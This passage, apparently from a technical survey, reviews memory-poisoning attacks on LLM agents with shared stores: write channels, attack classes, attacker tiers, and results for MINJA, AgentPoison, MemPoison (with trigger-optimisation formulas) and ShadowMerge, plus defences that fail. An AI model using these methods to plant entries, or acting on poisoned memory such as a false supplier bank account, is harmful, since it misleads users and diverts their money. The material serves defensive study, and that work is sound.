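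| Company-wide | Alice, Bob and any other employee who uses either agent; all suppliers who send invoices; anyone who can put text on any page that the research agent reads |

Suppose an attacker takes over the website of a supplier, Northgate Supplies, and posts a notice with a new bank account number. While comparing prices for Alice, the research agent reads the notice and stores "Northgate Supplies has a new bank account" with the number. Three weeks later, a genuine invoice from Northgate arrives. The payment agent searches memory for Northgate's bank details, retrieves the entry and may send the money to the attacker.

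This can happen when the payment agent works for Alice if each employee has one store, and also when it works for Bob, who never asked about Northgate's prices, if the whole company shares one. Giving each agent a private store keeps the entry out of the payment agent's searches, but the research agent can still send the new account number in a message. The payment agent could then save that number in its own store.

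Private stores also don't keep out all outside content. The payment agent has to read invoices, and a fraudulent invoice can contain a false account number too. The payment agent's private store leaves Alice's payments exposed to Bob's mistakes. A store for each employee prevents that but lets in the web pages, so neither scope is safer in every respect.

The number of possible paths grows quickly in a shared store. If n agents can all read and write, each of them can pass content to n − 1 others. The number of pairs of a writer and a different reader is therefore

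n(n − 1)

Two agents have two such pairs, ten agents have 90, and twenty have 380. With private stores there are none.

This counts the opportunities for one agent to influence another, and most of them may be harmless. If only k of the n agents read text from outsiders, the writer is exposed to such text in k(n − 1) pairs, which is nine pairs when one agent in ten reads the web. However, an agent that reads a planted entry can repeat it in its own entry, so blocking the direct path between two agents doesn't help if a third is allowed to read from the first and write to the second. Entries can also cause harm without an attacker, since one user's ordinary preference may be wrong for the next.

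### Permissions as a graph

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to give each user and agent access to part of a shared store. The permissions form a graph that links users to the agents they may use and agents to the resources they may access, and these links can change over time. AAIF describes a private and a shared tier of memory, with provenance attached to every stored fragment.

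Permissions are more useful when each memory entry also records its provenance. If an entry records that it came from a confidential contract, the system can check whether the person and agent requesting it may still see that contract. If Bob moves to another department and loses access to the contract, the system can withhold from him the entries that agents derived from it. With only a `user_id` filter, someone would have to find and relabel those entries.

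In this design, an agent receives only entries that the current permissions allow, provided that the links and provenance are correct and every read of the store goes through the check. The last condition can be hard to meet. MemClaw's developers, who run another governed memory service, found a way around one of their own scope checks in production.

Even if permissions were enforced perfectly, the false bank account number could reach the payment agent. Alice is allowed to use both agents, the research agent is allowed to read the supplier's website, and the company may want the payment agent to know about suppliers, so no permission would be violated. The provenance would help an investigator by showing that the number came from a website, but it wouldn't show whether the number was right. The company would need another rule, such as one that bars the payment agent from taking bank details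 from websites.

### Memory managed by the operating layer

Lum and Zhang use a simpler rule and focus more on where the system enforces it. Their design runs on AIOS, a framework that treats agents somewhat like programs. Its kernel, the layer that provides common services to all agents, handles retrieval and places the selected entries in the prompt. Because agents don't run the search, they can't access private entries by leaving a filter out of their own code.

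Each entry m records its user, its owner o (the agent that wrote it), its type, its content and a sharing policy s. An agent a may see the entry under this rule:

visible(m, a) = true if o = a or s = "shared"; otherwise false

If the sharing policy is missing or malformed, the kernel treats the entry as private, so a developer's mistake is more likely to hide an entry than to expose it. But the policy has only two settings, so an agent can't share an entry with the payment agent while hiding it from a third agent, which a permission graph would allow.

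The kernel also numbers each user's writes and makes a new search wait for all earlier writes to finish, so that an agent doesn't read before another has finished writing. After five seconds the search runs anyway, so a slow write may leave an answer incomplete, but the visibility rule still applies.

In 450 trials where every entry was private, Lum and Zhang found that no entries reached another agent. In 450 trials with shared preferences and tasks, the kernel retrieved 1,798 entries, none of them from the private conversation records. These results show that the rule worked in normal use, but the trials didn't include an agent trying to break it or test settings between the two extremes.

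One possible attack targets how the kernel identifies the user. The kernel limits each search to one user before applying the visibility rule, so the rule doesn't mention the user. To identify that user, the kernel looks for an identifier in the request. If there is none, it tries the most recently registered session, then a list of users it has seen before, and finally the agent's own identifier. Lum and Zhang acknowledge that a malicious agent might register itself as the latest session for another user. The kernel would then apply the visibility rule correctly, but to the wrong user's entries.

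They also state that the kernel protects visibility but not integrity, so a malicious agent that records user preferences can still give the answering agent a false picture of the user. An honest agent that believes a hostile web page can do the same. In the supplier example, the research agent owns the entry with the false bank account and has marked it as shared, so the kernel delivers it to the payment agent as designed.

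## Threat analysis: who can write to memory, and why agents trust it

In the supplier example, the research agent wrote the false bank account to memory. Dash and colleagues studied how agents come to write such entries and identified four write channels, which differ in what starts a write and what determines its content.

- *Explicit instruction.* Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as told. The text should come from the user, but a web page can contain the same words.
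- *Standing policy.* The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful. The model judges everything it reads against that policy, so any document may lead to a write.
- *Compaction.* When the context window fills up or a session ends, the agent condenses the interaction into memory. The model's summary determines what survives.
- *Experience to procedure.* After completing a task, recovering from an error or receiving a correction, the agent turns the steps it took into a skill.

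Dash and colleagues call the result of an explicit instruction a direct write, because the instruction supplies the content of the entry. Writes through the other three channels are inferred, because the model decides what to keep. The same finished task can enter memory through explicit instruction, if the user asks the agent to save it as a skill, or through experience to procedure, if the agent decides to do so by itself. A filter that blocks the word "remember" therefore protects only one of the four channels.

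### Nine weaknesses in three layers

Dash and colleagues trace the danger in these channels to nine weaknesses, which they group by layer. Two are in the model. It has no boundary between instructions and content, which makes prompt injection possible, and it can't reliably identify the source of a statement when its context contains text from several sources.

Two more weaknesses are in the prompts. Retention policies are often vague. For example, OpenClaw's system prompt instructed the agent to save relevant or important information, and a well-written falsehood can easily seem to be either. Compaction prompts usually don't instruct the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

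The remaining five lie in the software around the model:

- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to write it and its storage.
- User messages, web pages, tool results and old memories all share one context.
- An outsider can bring on compaction by supplying a long text. Hermes condenses its memory at 2,200 characters, roughly 350 words.
- The agent saves new skills without inspection.
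- An agent that improves its own skills can reinforce a harmful step.

The last weakness is specific to agents like Hermes, which revise a skill after using it and treat every step that ran without an error as sound. Fetching a file from an attacker's server produces no error, so later revisions keep the step, and other steps may come to depend on it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) gives some experimental support for concern about skills. It compared attacks through session context, memory and reusable skills, and those through skills worked best overall.

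The nine weaknesses overlap. Dash and colleagues describe the missing inspection of skills as a special case of the missing check on entries. Grouping the weaknesses by layer is more useful than counting them, because the layers show what a developer can change. A developer can easily rewrite a vague prompt and can feasibly add a check to the software, but a developer who uses someone else's model can't make it separate instructions from data.

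### Six classes of attack

The channels and weaknesses together give six classes of attack.

| Attack class | Channel | Signal | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Explicit instruction | Strong | Puts an order to remember something into a page, file or email |
| Conditional command insertion | Explicit instruction | Strong | Tells the agent to save something once the user says "yes" |
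| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Compaction | Strong | Repeats a claim in several wordings so that the summary keeps it |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | Standing policy | Weak | States a falsehood that looks worth keeping |
| False precedent insertion | Standing policy | Weak | Supplies a log of a successful task that never took place |
| Skill-procedure insertion | Experience to procedure | Weak | Adds a harmful step to a task that the agent will turn into a skill |

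A strong-signal attack contains wording that a filter could recognise, such as an instruction on a web page to remember for future sessions that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity after the password). The network guide mentioned earlier is a weak-signal attack, which has no such wording. It describes re-entering one's credentials at a certain address as normal, and it reads like any other guide. To recognise the attack, a filter would need information that the address belongs to a criminal.

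The boundary between strong and weak signals is less sharp than it appears in the table. Dash and colleagues list "the user requires" among the phrases that mark an explicit command, yet their weak-signal examples include an email saying that the user requires all authentication steps to be skipped. Their example of salience-driven poisoning, which they class as strong, repeats in three wordings that two-factor authentication is optional, and any one of those sentences alone would look like a weak-signal attack.

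### Which attacks apply to mem0

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes rather than mem0, but their classification of channels also fits mem0's extraction step. Extraction is mainly a standing-policy channel, in which the extraction prompt is the policy and the model applies it to each exchange. Even a user who says "remember this" can't write to memory directly, because the model still determines what to keep and how to word it. An application can open the explicit channel by giving its agent a memory tool, such as `add_memories` in OpenMemory. A command on a web page could then prompt the agent to call it.

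Two of the six classes don't arise in mem0's extraction step. Mem0 extracts entries after each exchange instead of waiting for the context window to fill, so an attacker gains nothing by padding a document to force compaction. The conversation summary in the 2025 pipeline is a partial exception, because repeating a claim might get it into the summary. Skill-procedure insertion doesn't arise because extraction produces facts, not skills that the agent runs and revises. A developer who builds skills from mem0's entries would reintroduce that risk.

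The other four classes can work, though often only through the agent's own words. If an application gives mem0 just the user's messages and the agent's replies, text from a hostile web page reaches extraction only when the agent repeats it, though one sentence in a summary is enough. A false precedent can enter the same way if the agent reports the invented log as work already done.

Conditional commands are particularly well suited to attacking this design. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a document tells the agent to record a 90-day exemption from two-factor authentication if the user answers "yes", "ok" or "sure". The agent summarises the document and asks a question, and the user says yes. Mem0 would receive the question and answer together, so its extraction model could reasonably conclude that the user had confirmed the exemption.

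Lin and colleagues note that mem0's 2025 paper specifies no procedure for authorising writes or restoring an earlier state of memory. They contrast mem0 with MemOS, a memory system whose published design includes provenance, version records and snapshots. They disclose that some of them also worked on MemOS, and they compared published descriptions without testing either system.

### Who can write to a shared store

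Dash and colleagues consider an outsider who attacks by putting text where an agent will read it. The attacker can't see the memory store, speak to the agent as its user or change the system prompt, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on. Their analysis excludes stores that several users share, so it leaves out some of the people best placed to attack.

Lin and colleagues group published attacks by the access they require. Attacks on shared memory can similarly be ordered by how much control the attacker has over an entry, from most to least.

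An attacker with direct database access can write any text under any user's name. The text skips extraction, and the attacker can also fill in the metadata, so the entry may have a false provenance record. Such access usually requires stolen credentials or a software flaw, such as the missing identity checks in OpenMemory's API.

An ordinary user of a shared agent has to get text through the extraction step, but can talk to the agent repeatedly, study its answers and reword whatever failed. Wang and colleagues point out that the whole conversation can look harmless, because the agent itself chooses what to store. Most designs also trust the user's words more than any other input, even when the user is a malicious colleague.

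An attacker who writes a web page or email has neither advantage, but needs no account, and one page can reach every agent that reads it.

An agent that an attacker has misled writes to memory under its own name and with its usual permissions, so the new entry looks like the agent's legitimate work and a rule that blocks entries from outsiders lets it through. However, the attacker no longer controls the wording, which may change each time an agent rewrites the claim.

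Users can also create harmful entries by accident. Suppose Alice tells a shared assistant that the financial year starts in April, which is true for her subsidiary. The assistant stores "The financial year starts in April" and later uses it to prepare figures for Bob, whose subsidiary starts its year in January. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem unintentional cross-user contamination. A filter for hostile text wouldn't catch the entry, because Alice told the truth. The problem is that the assistant stored her statement without recording which subsidiary it applies to.

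Per-user isolation gives each user a separate store and verifies who is asking. It would keep Alice's statement away from Bob, but it offers less protection against some of the other writers.

| Source of the entry | What isolation prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with direct database access | Nothing, if the access covers every store | Planted entries in anyone's memory |
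| A malicious user | Planting entries in other users' memory | Entries in that user's own memory |
| The author of a page or email | Spread from one reader's memory to another's | A separate planted entry for each user whose agent reads the text |
| A misled agent | Spread to other users' memory | Spread among agents that serve the same user |
| An honest user | Confusion between users | Confusion between that user's own projects |

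Isolation therefore works best against people inside the group, but the group loses the common knowledge it wanted from a shared memory. In mem0, isolation also requires care with OR filters that can mix users' records.

### From writing to sharing and deletion

Lin and colleagues cover the shared stores that Dash and colleagues leave out. They divide the life of a memory into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. This scheme is useful because it connects a cause in one phase with harm in another, as the false account number for Northgate Supplies illustrates.

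The research agent *writes* the number after reading the hacked website. During *storage*, the system may combine the entry with other notes into a general lesson about paying Northgate. Lin and colleagues warn that such a lesson can rank higher in later searches than its sources and look more authoritative. They add that rules favouring recently or frequently used entries may preserve a planted entry. mem0's memory decay feature could have this effect, since every retrieval makes the entry look useful.

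When an invoice arrives, the payment agent *retrieves* the number, and *execution* begins once the number influences its plan. The agent might then *share* the false information in any of three directions that Lin and colleagues distinguish: sideways to another agent, upwards from one employee's memory to the company's, or forwards in time to later sessions. The upward step needs particular care because an entry that Alice's agent collected for a price comparison becomes available for tasks nobody had in mind when the agent wrote it.

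*Forgetting* is difficult for the same reason. After an administrator deletes the research agent's entry, copies may survive in a summary, a search index or the payment agent's own notes. Lin and colleagues cite a study of agents that learn skills from earlier skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

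Lin and colleagues also distinguish four goals. *Integrity* means that entries stay accurate and carry no more authority than they should. *Confidentiality* means that the wrong people can't see entries, and *availability* means that true entries stay usable. *Governance*, which applies to the other three, means accountable control over who adds, reads, changes and deletes entries. The goals can conflict. A strict filter protects integrity but may discard true entries, and restoring memory to last week's state may bring back something that a user has since asked the company to erase.

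### The argument from lost provenance

Both Dash and colleagues and Lin and colleagues hold that a planted entry is more dangerous than the same words on a web page. The reasoning has three premises, although writers often leave the third unstated:

1. When an agent stores outside content, the content loses its source.
2. When the agent retrieves the entry later, it treats the entry as its own knowledge.
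3. The entry stays in the store and continues to reach the agent.

If all three hold, a stranger who gets one entry into memory gains lasting authority that the original web page never had.

The evidence for the first premise is good. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells readers to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitoring. The model that writes memory records this as the user's own workflow. In the paper's tests, several small open models wrote memory entries for scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. In 95.8% to 100% of the malicious cases, the entry presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

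The prompt in that test asked for helpful memories and didn't mention how far to trust each source, so the result shows what these models do by default. Extraction can also distort honest input. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which memory writers recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even without an attack. Lin and colleagues describe another study in which stored notes sometimes worded a claim more confidently than the user had.

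But systems don't have to lose the source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a memory write can start from user input, a document, a tool result, feedback, the agent's own reflections or another agent's message. Software can record which of these it was. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, kept such a record separately from mem0, and it survived when mem0 rewrote the entries' text. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) adds that a memory manager, which chooses what to store, gives developers a natural place for a check, unlike a summariser that must condense the whole context window. The first premise therefore describes common practice and could become false with better software.

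The second premise is weaker. An entry can look authoritative without the agent acting on it. When Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smaller models in Xu and colleagues' test, wrote the memories, 99.0% of the malicious cases produced an entry with false authority, but only 8.3% led to the unauthorised action. Some of the gap may arise because rewriting removed details that the attack needed. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* provides evidence for the premise: agents that resisted most attacks within a single interaction remained vulnerable when the content took effect in a later one. The cleanest test would give an agent the same sentence once as a memory and once as a web page, with everything else unchanged, and compare how often it obeyed.

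Telling the model to treat memory as untrusted, an obvious reply to the second premise, is impractical for entries without a source. An agent that distrusts every entry can't rely on a record of the user's allergy or the project's launch date, so it loses the benefit of having a memory. To distrust only the entries that came from outsiders, it needs to know which ones those are, but under the first premise it has lost that information.

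Xu and colleagues tested a version of this reply by inferring each entry's source from its wording. A strict rule blocked every legitimate action along with the attacks, while a permissive one let through 98.4% of the attacks. The team also had the memory writer include readable notes about sources. With Qwen2.5-3B as the writer, the unauthorised action followed in 96.7% of the 30 invented malicious scenarios with the notes and 86.7% without them. With so few scenarios, the difference may be due to chance, but the notes showed no sign of helping. A larger model with clear instructions for using the notes might do better.

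MPBench included a warning at an earlier stage. In its email, Slack and web cases, the agent received the hostile text with a label and an instruction to treat it as untrusted data. The published results don't separate these cases from the rest, so readers can't tell how much the warning helped.

Louck gives a more formal reason to doubt any rule based on wording. Let a defence D assign each entry x a level of authority, from untrusted through agent to trusted. The defence is *malleable* if an attacker can bring about some transformation τ, without approval from a trusted source, such that

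D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Louck considers three transformations. The agent may paraphrase hostile text into its own note, a trusted tool may return text that an attacker supplied, or several planted entries may appear to confirm one another. The entry "Northgate's account number has changed" could come from a hacked website or from the finance director. A rule that checks only the wording cannot block the hacker's entry without also blocking the director's.

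Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a system, on a simplified system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The check showed that defences allow a forbidden action if they rely on content, or on a derivation history that content can alter. The result covers consequential actions such as payments, but not wrong answers.

As the Northgate example showed, knowing an entry's source doesn't establish whether the entry is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that assigns trust by channel, with user messages above web pages and tool results, and acknowledges that an untrusted entry may be accurate and a trusted one wrong. This limitation is most serious in shared memory, where a malicious colleague uses a trusted channel and Alice's statement about the financial year has a known, honest source. Provenance helps in these cases only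 if it identifies the individual user and the system also records whom the statement applies to.

The third premise depends on the memory system. A planted entry reaches the model in every Hermes session, but in mem0 only when it matches a request. With ADD-only extraction, later mem0 conversations can no longer overwrite the entry. In some agents, later memory updates even renew the planted content, as in an attack described by Lin and colleagues.

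The argument shows that one write can have lasting authority, but not how likely that is. OpenClaw and Hermes share three of the four write channels, yet in MPBench Hermes stored planted content about twice as often as OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's more permissive retention policy and low compaction threshold. A list of channels and weaknesses can't predict how much such settings will matter.

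## Controlled attacks, from direct writing to ordinary conversation

Early experiments on memory poisoning gave the attacker a lot of help. In AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker writes entries directly into the agent's database and uses an optimisation program to find a trigger that retrieves them. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an attacker could get the entries stored. Wang and colleagues object that real attackers usually have only a chat window.

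MINJA, published by Dong, Xu and colleagues in 2025, needs only that chat window. It targets agents that save past requests with their solutions and reuse them as examples for all users. Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The attacker asks about the first patient and adds a plausible reason for looking under the second patient's number. The agent accepts the reason and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the reason each time, until the saved entry looks harmless. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the original tests as a storage rate above 95% and attack success above 70% on most datasets.

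### A store that already holds records

Sunil and colleagues suspected that these rates depended on a nearly empty store. They repeated the attack on an agent for electronic health records, using 50 versions of the false redirection. Every version involved the same two patients and the same question about how long the first patient's last stay in intensive care was. The agent searched its memory by edit distance, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another.

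They attacked an empty store first, and then one with six legitimate entries, two of which concerned the same patient.

| Legitimate entries | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: "injection success" | GPT-4o-mini: follow rate | Llama-3.1-8B: "injection success" | Llama-3.1-8B: follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 52.94% |
| Six | 3 | 26.67% | 6.67% | 99.95% | 0% |
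| Six | 5 | 50% | 20% | 93.94% | 13.33% |
| Six | 10 | 100% | 38% | 97.87% | 27.27% |

When the agent retrieved three entries, having six legitimate ones in memory was enough to stop most of the attacks. Two of the six were about the same patient and competed with the planted entries for the three places. They had an advantage because each planted entry contained a false reason and a second patient number, and every extra character increased its distance from the doctor's question. Embeddings don't penalise length in this way, so six legitimate entries might give less protection in a system like mem0.

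Increasing the number of malicious requests from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving more entries helped the attacker. In the last row, the store held about ten entries (six legitimate and four malicious), so the agent was probably reading all of them. Even so, GPT-4o-mini followed the planted entries in only 38% of cases, compared with 62% when the store had been empty. The correct examples probably reduced the influence of the planted ones.

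Sunil and colleagues use "injection success" in two senses. For GPT-4o-mini, they explain it as the rate at which the malicious entry reaches the model's context (retrieval), but for Llama, as the rate at which the memory accepts the entry (storage). The number of trials is also unclear, because 50 trials can't produce a figure such as 6.67% or 52.94%.

The planted entry competes only with records that resemble the doctor's question. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, whose store might hold millions of records, but if nobody has asked about a patient before, the attacker is in nearly the same position as with an empty store.

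### Two defences for the health-record agent

The same study proposes two defences. The first, *input and output moderation*, checks a request for suspicious phrases before the agent runs it, and uses a language model if this check is inconclusive. It then inspects the agent's code and answer, deducts points for each problem, and lets the agent save the exchange only if enough points remain. Sunil and colleagues report no separate results for this defence.

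*Memory sanitisation* gives every candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on a guard model's assessment, the safety of the code, the presence of known redirection phrases, and whether the answer matches the dataset's answer key. A working hospital has no answer key for new questions, so this last check makes the test easier than real use. The score falls as an entry ages, and the agent ignores entries below a threshold.

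The team ran 101 malicious requests against the second defence, once with GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard and once with Gemini-2.0-Flash in both roles. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence kept poison out of the memory by rejecting all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. Only two of the 101 malicious requests appear among the rejections at this layer, and the guard had probably stopped many of the others earlier.

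With Gemini, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0. Of those, 54 were malicious. A retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them. Reducing trust scores with age wouldn't have separated malicious entries from legitimate ones either, since entries of the same age would lose trust at the same rate.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence measured the model's confidence instead of the entry's safety. They suggest checking such claims against a database that the agent cannot modify. A patient register, for example, would show that the first patient's number had never changed.

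### What extraction does to a planted entry

MINJA's targets saved whole exchanges, so the attack never had to get through an extraction step. Two later attacks also leave open whether planted text would survive extraction. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false records of past experience, and *Zombie Agents* (2026) uses injections that reinforce themselves in agents that revise their own memory. Wang and colleagues point out that MemoryGraft assumes the agent stores every input. In *ShadowMerge* (2026), Luo, Kang and colleagues add that both attacks mainly target plain text records and depend on the wording surviving until retrieval.

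Wang and colleagues tested the effect of extraction directly. They built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, each with 2,000 harmless entries and 100 test questions, and planted one entry in a single turn of conversation. They compared plain storage, which keeps text as it is, with three systems that rewrite it. A-Mem turns conversations into linked notes, and LangMem turns them into structured records. The third system was mem0, running its 2025 pipeline.

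The table gives follow rates for the personal, medical and financial agents, in that order, on requests that contain the trigger. MemPoison is the team's own attack, and it shares its name with a separate paper by Gao and colleagues.

| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0.72 / 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0 / 0 |
| MINJA | 0.45 / 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.14 |
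| MemPoison | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.91 |

AgentPoison's success rate falls from about half to almost zero on mem0. Its trigger is a phrase unrelated to the harmful content, so extraction may drop the phrase as noise, store it in a separate entry from that content, or reword it so that later requests no longer match it.

On mem0, AgentPoison's trigger and content both survived storage in only 7% of attempts against the medical agent and 1% against the financial agent, so most of those attacks failed at that stage. With the personal agent, both survived in 57% of attempts, but the planted entry was the top search result for only 3% of requests, which suggests that it had been split or reworded.

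Another control simply placed MemPoison's own trigger next to the harmful content. Mem0 kept both in about half of the attempts but never returned that content as the top result.

Extraction rarely stopped the false content itself. When Wang and colleagues submitted it without a trigger, mem0 stored it in 97% to 100% of attempts. False statements that look like ordinary facts are easily stored, so extraction protects mainly against attacks that also need a particular phrase to be stored with them.

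The comparison with MINJA is less informative because MINJA scored only 0.06 on the medical agent even with plain storage, which doesn't rewrite its text. Extraction does shorten or divide the chain of reasoning that MINJA relies on, but the score was already low without it. MINJA tailors each entry to one question, so a single entry is unlikely to work on a wide range of questions.

### How MemPoison survives

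MemPoison tries to stop extraction from dropping, splitting or rewording the attack text. It uses a language model to write a sentence in which the trigger and the harmful content depend on each other, so that extraction is likely to keep both in one entry. It also makes the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names unchanged.

The attacker also chooses the trigger for its effect on embeddings. Let xᵢ be one of B sample texts with the trigger added, E(xᵢ) its embedding and μ the average of these embeddings. Let cₙ be the centre of one of N clusters of ordinary text, and δ a chosen safety distance. The search tries to make two quantities small:

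concentration = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖E(xᵢ) − μ‖²

isolation = (1/BN) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖E(xᵢ) − cₙ‖)

The first is small when texts with the trigger lie close together, whatever their subject. The second reaches zero when all these texts are at least δ from the centres of ordinary text. Requests with the trigger therefore land near the planted entry, and other requests land elsewhere. On mem0, the agents' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within three points of their accuracy without an attack.

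Wang and colleagues removed these features one at a time on mem0. The figures again follow the order personal, medical, financial.

| Version of the attack | Storage rate | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.98 / 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.91 |
| Without the connecting sentence | 0.50 / 0.58 / 0.49 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Without the resemblance to a name | 0.88 / 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.68 / 0.36 / 0.62 |
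| Without concentration | 0.96 / 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 0.30 / 0.21 |
| Without isolation | 0.98 / 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.62 / 0.32 |

The connecting sentence matters most. The two embedding measures hardly affect storage, but without them the planted entry often ranks below ordinary entries in the search. Three-token triggers worked best, because a single token didn't control retrieval reliably and the extraction model reworded longer triggers more often.

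In MemPoison's tests, one planted entry remained the top result for more than 95% of triggered requests as the number of harmless entries rose from 1,000 to 7,000. But six legitimate entries had been enough to defeat most attacks in the health-record study, because MINJA's planted entries competed with them for ordinary questions. MemPoison's trigger instead moves the request to a region of the embedding space where legitimate entries are rare, so a large store alone gives little protection against this kind of trigger.

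An attacker may not know which embedding model the target uses. Wang and colleagues optimised triggers on one model and tested them on others, using eight models in all, and most combinations worked. The attack transferred best to models that place even unrelated texts close together, and was weaker against aMPNet, which spreads them out more evenly.

### The model that writes and the model that answers

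With mem0 as the memory system, MemPoison's follow rate was high for all seven models tested to answer the user. It was 0.85 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, and ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the other five.

The results differed in Hermes, where the same model decides what to remember and later answers questions. Wang and colleagues used the normal chat interface to present a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference, then asked medical questions in a new session. The table compares the four models used in both tests.

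| Model | Follow rate when mem0 writes | Storage rate in Hermes | Follow rate in Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Claude usually declined to store the recommendation, but once the entry was in memory, Claude followed it about 60% of the time (0.12 out of 0.20). Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training helps more when a model decides what to save than when it reads something already saved. If that is right, a developer who uses a cautious model for answers and a cheap one for extraction would do better to use the cautious model for extraction.

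The evidence for this comes mostly from one model, and the two tests differ in other ways. Hermes loads its persistent memory at the start of every session, so the trigger doesn't have to rank high in a search to be loaded. Claude's refusal to save harmful medical advice also doesn't show that it would refuse to save a false bank account number, which looks more ordinary.

### Filters and rewording as defences

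Wang and colleagues tried two defences against MemPoison. The first rejects entries with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A lenient limit of 200 left the follow rate at 0.88. The strictest limit, 75, lowered it to 0.40 but also discarded so many legitimate entries that accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 0.71. AgentPoison's follow rate was zero at that limit, because its text is less natural.

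The second defence has another language model paraphrase each entry before storage and each request before retrieval. This stopped AgentPoison completely, but MemPoison still succeeded on 77% to 89% of triggered requests, depending on which model did the paraphrasing. This is unsurprising because MemPoison's design accounts for a model rewriting its text.

These defence tests probably used plain storage, since the control that placed the trigger next to the content scored 0.59 under the most lenient perplexity filter but zero on mem0 with no filter. If so, the figures don't show how either defence would work combined with extraction.

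The planted entry also survived routine changes to the memory. The follow rate was still at least 0.90 after 40 more rounds of harmless conversation, in which the system merged, updated or forgot entries. Merging did more damage to the legitimate entries, and accuracy fell from 0.93 after ten rounds to 0.81 after 40.

### What MemPoison assumes

MemPoison's follow rates apply only to requests that contain the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest getting it into a request by hiding it in a document that the user asks the agent to summarise, or by choosing a phrase that the user is likely to type. But an optimised trigger may not be a phrase that anyone would normally type. If one request in fifty contained the trigger, a follow rate of 0.95 would mean that the attack affected about 2% of all requests.

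The attacker also needs a way to get the entry into memory, which a colleague with access to a shared assistant already has. For agents with separate memories, Wang and colleagues propose planting the entry through a web page or an email, but in their experiments they planted it through conversation. An agent may repeat only part of a web page, so the carefully constructed sentence could fail to reach the extraction step intact.

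All the memory systems in the test retrieved entries by embedding. Wang and colleagues note that results may differ when a system also matches keywords, as mem0 has done since April 2026 with databases that support it.

### False relations in graph memory

Graph memory allows a different method of attack. Luo and colleagues assume that the attacker is an ordinary user of a shared agent who can't see the graph and sends one message. The attacker has to guess what another user will ask and which person, product or other entity the question will mention.

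Suppose the graph links Northgate Supplies to its bank account. The attacker's message causes the memory system to add a second relation of the same type, from Northgate to a different account. Both relations share the same entity, so a later question about Northgate's account can retrieve both. The attacker doesn't have to remove the true relation or give the false one a distinctive trigger.

ShadowMerge, as Luo and colleagues call their attack, constructs the message in three stages. It selects an entity that later questions are likely to retrieve, designs a relation that conflicts with the expected true one, and phrases that relation as a natural remark that extraction will convert back into the same relation. The attacker chooses the message P to maximise the chance that a target question q* retrieves the false relation:

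P(relation stored in the right place | P) × P(relation retrieved for q* | stored in the right place, P)

The tests ran on mem0's graph memory, using GPT-5.5 for both extraction and answering. The 113 separate attacks targeted a medical assistant, a shopping assistant and an agent that uses workplace tools. Each began with 20 background conversations and one legitimate exchange about the chosen entity. After the attacker's message, other users asked five related questions and ten unrelated ones.

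| Attack | Medical | Shopping | Tools | Average follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 0.350 | 0.441 | 0.076 | 0.289 |
| MINJA, adapted | 0.155 | 0.725 | 0 | 0.293 |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 0.130 | 0.625 | 0.550 | 0.435 |
| ShadowMerge | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.970 | 0.938 |

GRAGPoison attacks document collections that a system has turned into a graph. Luo and colleagues adapted it to send its false relation and supporting statements as ordinary messages. Its relations reached the answering model for 58% of the questions, compared with 95% for ShadowMerge's. ShadowMerge's false relation was also usually the first result. The tool agent had instructions to verify details such as amounts and recipients before risky actions, but it followed the false relation 97% of the time.

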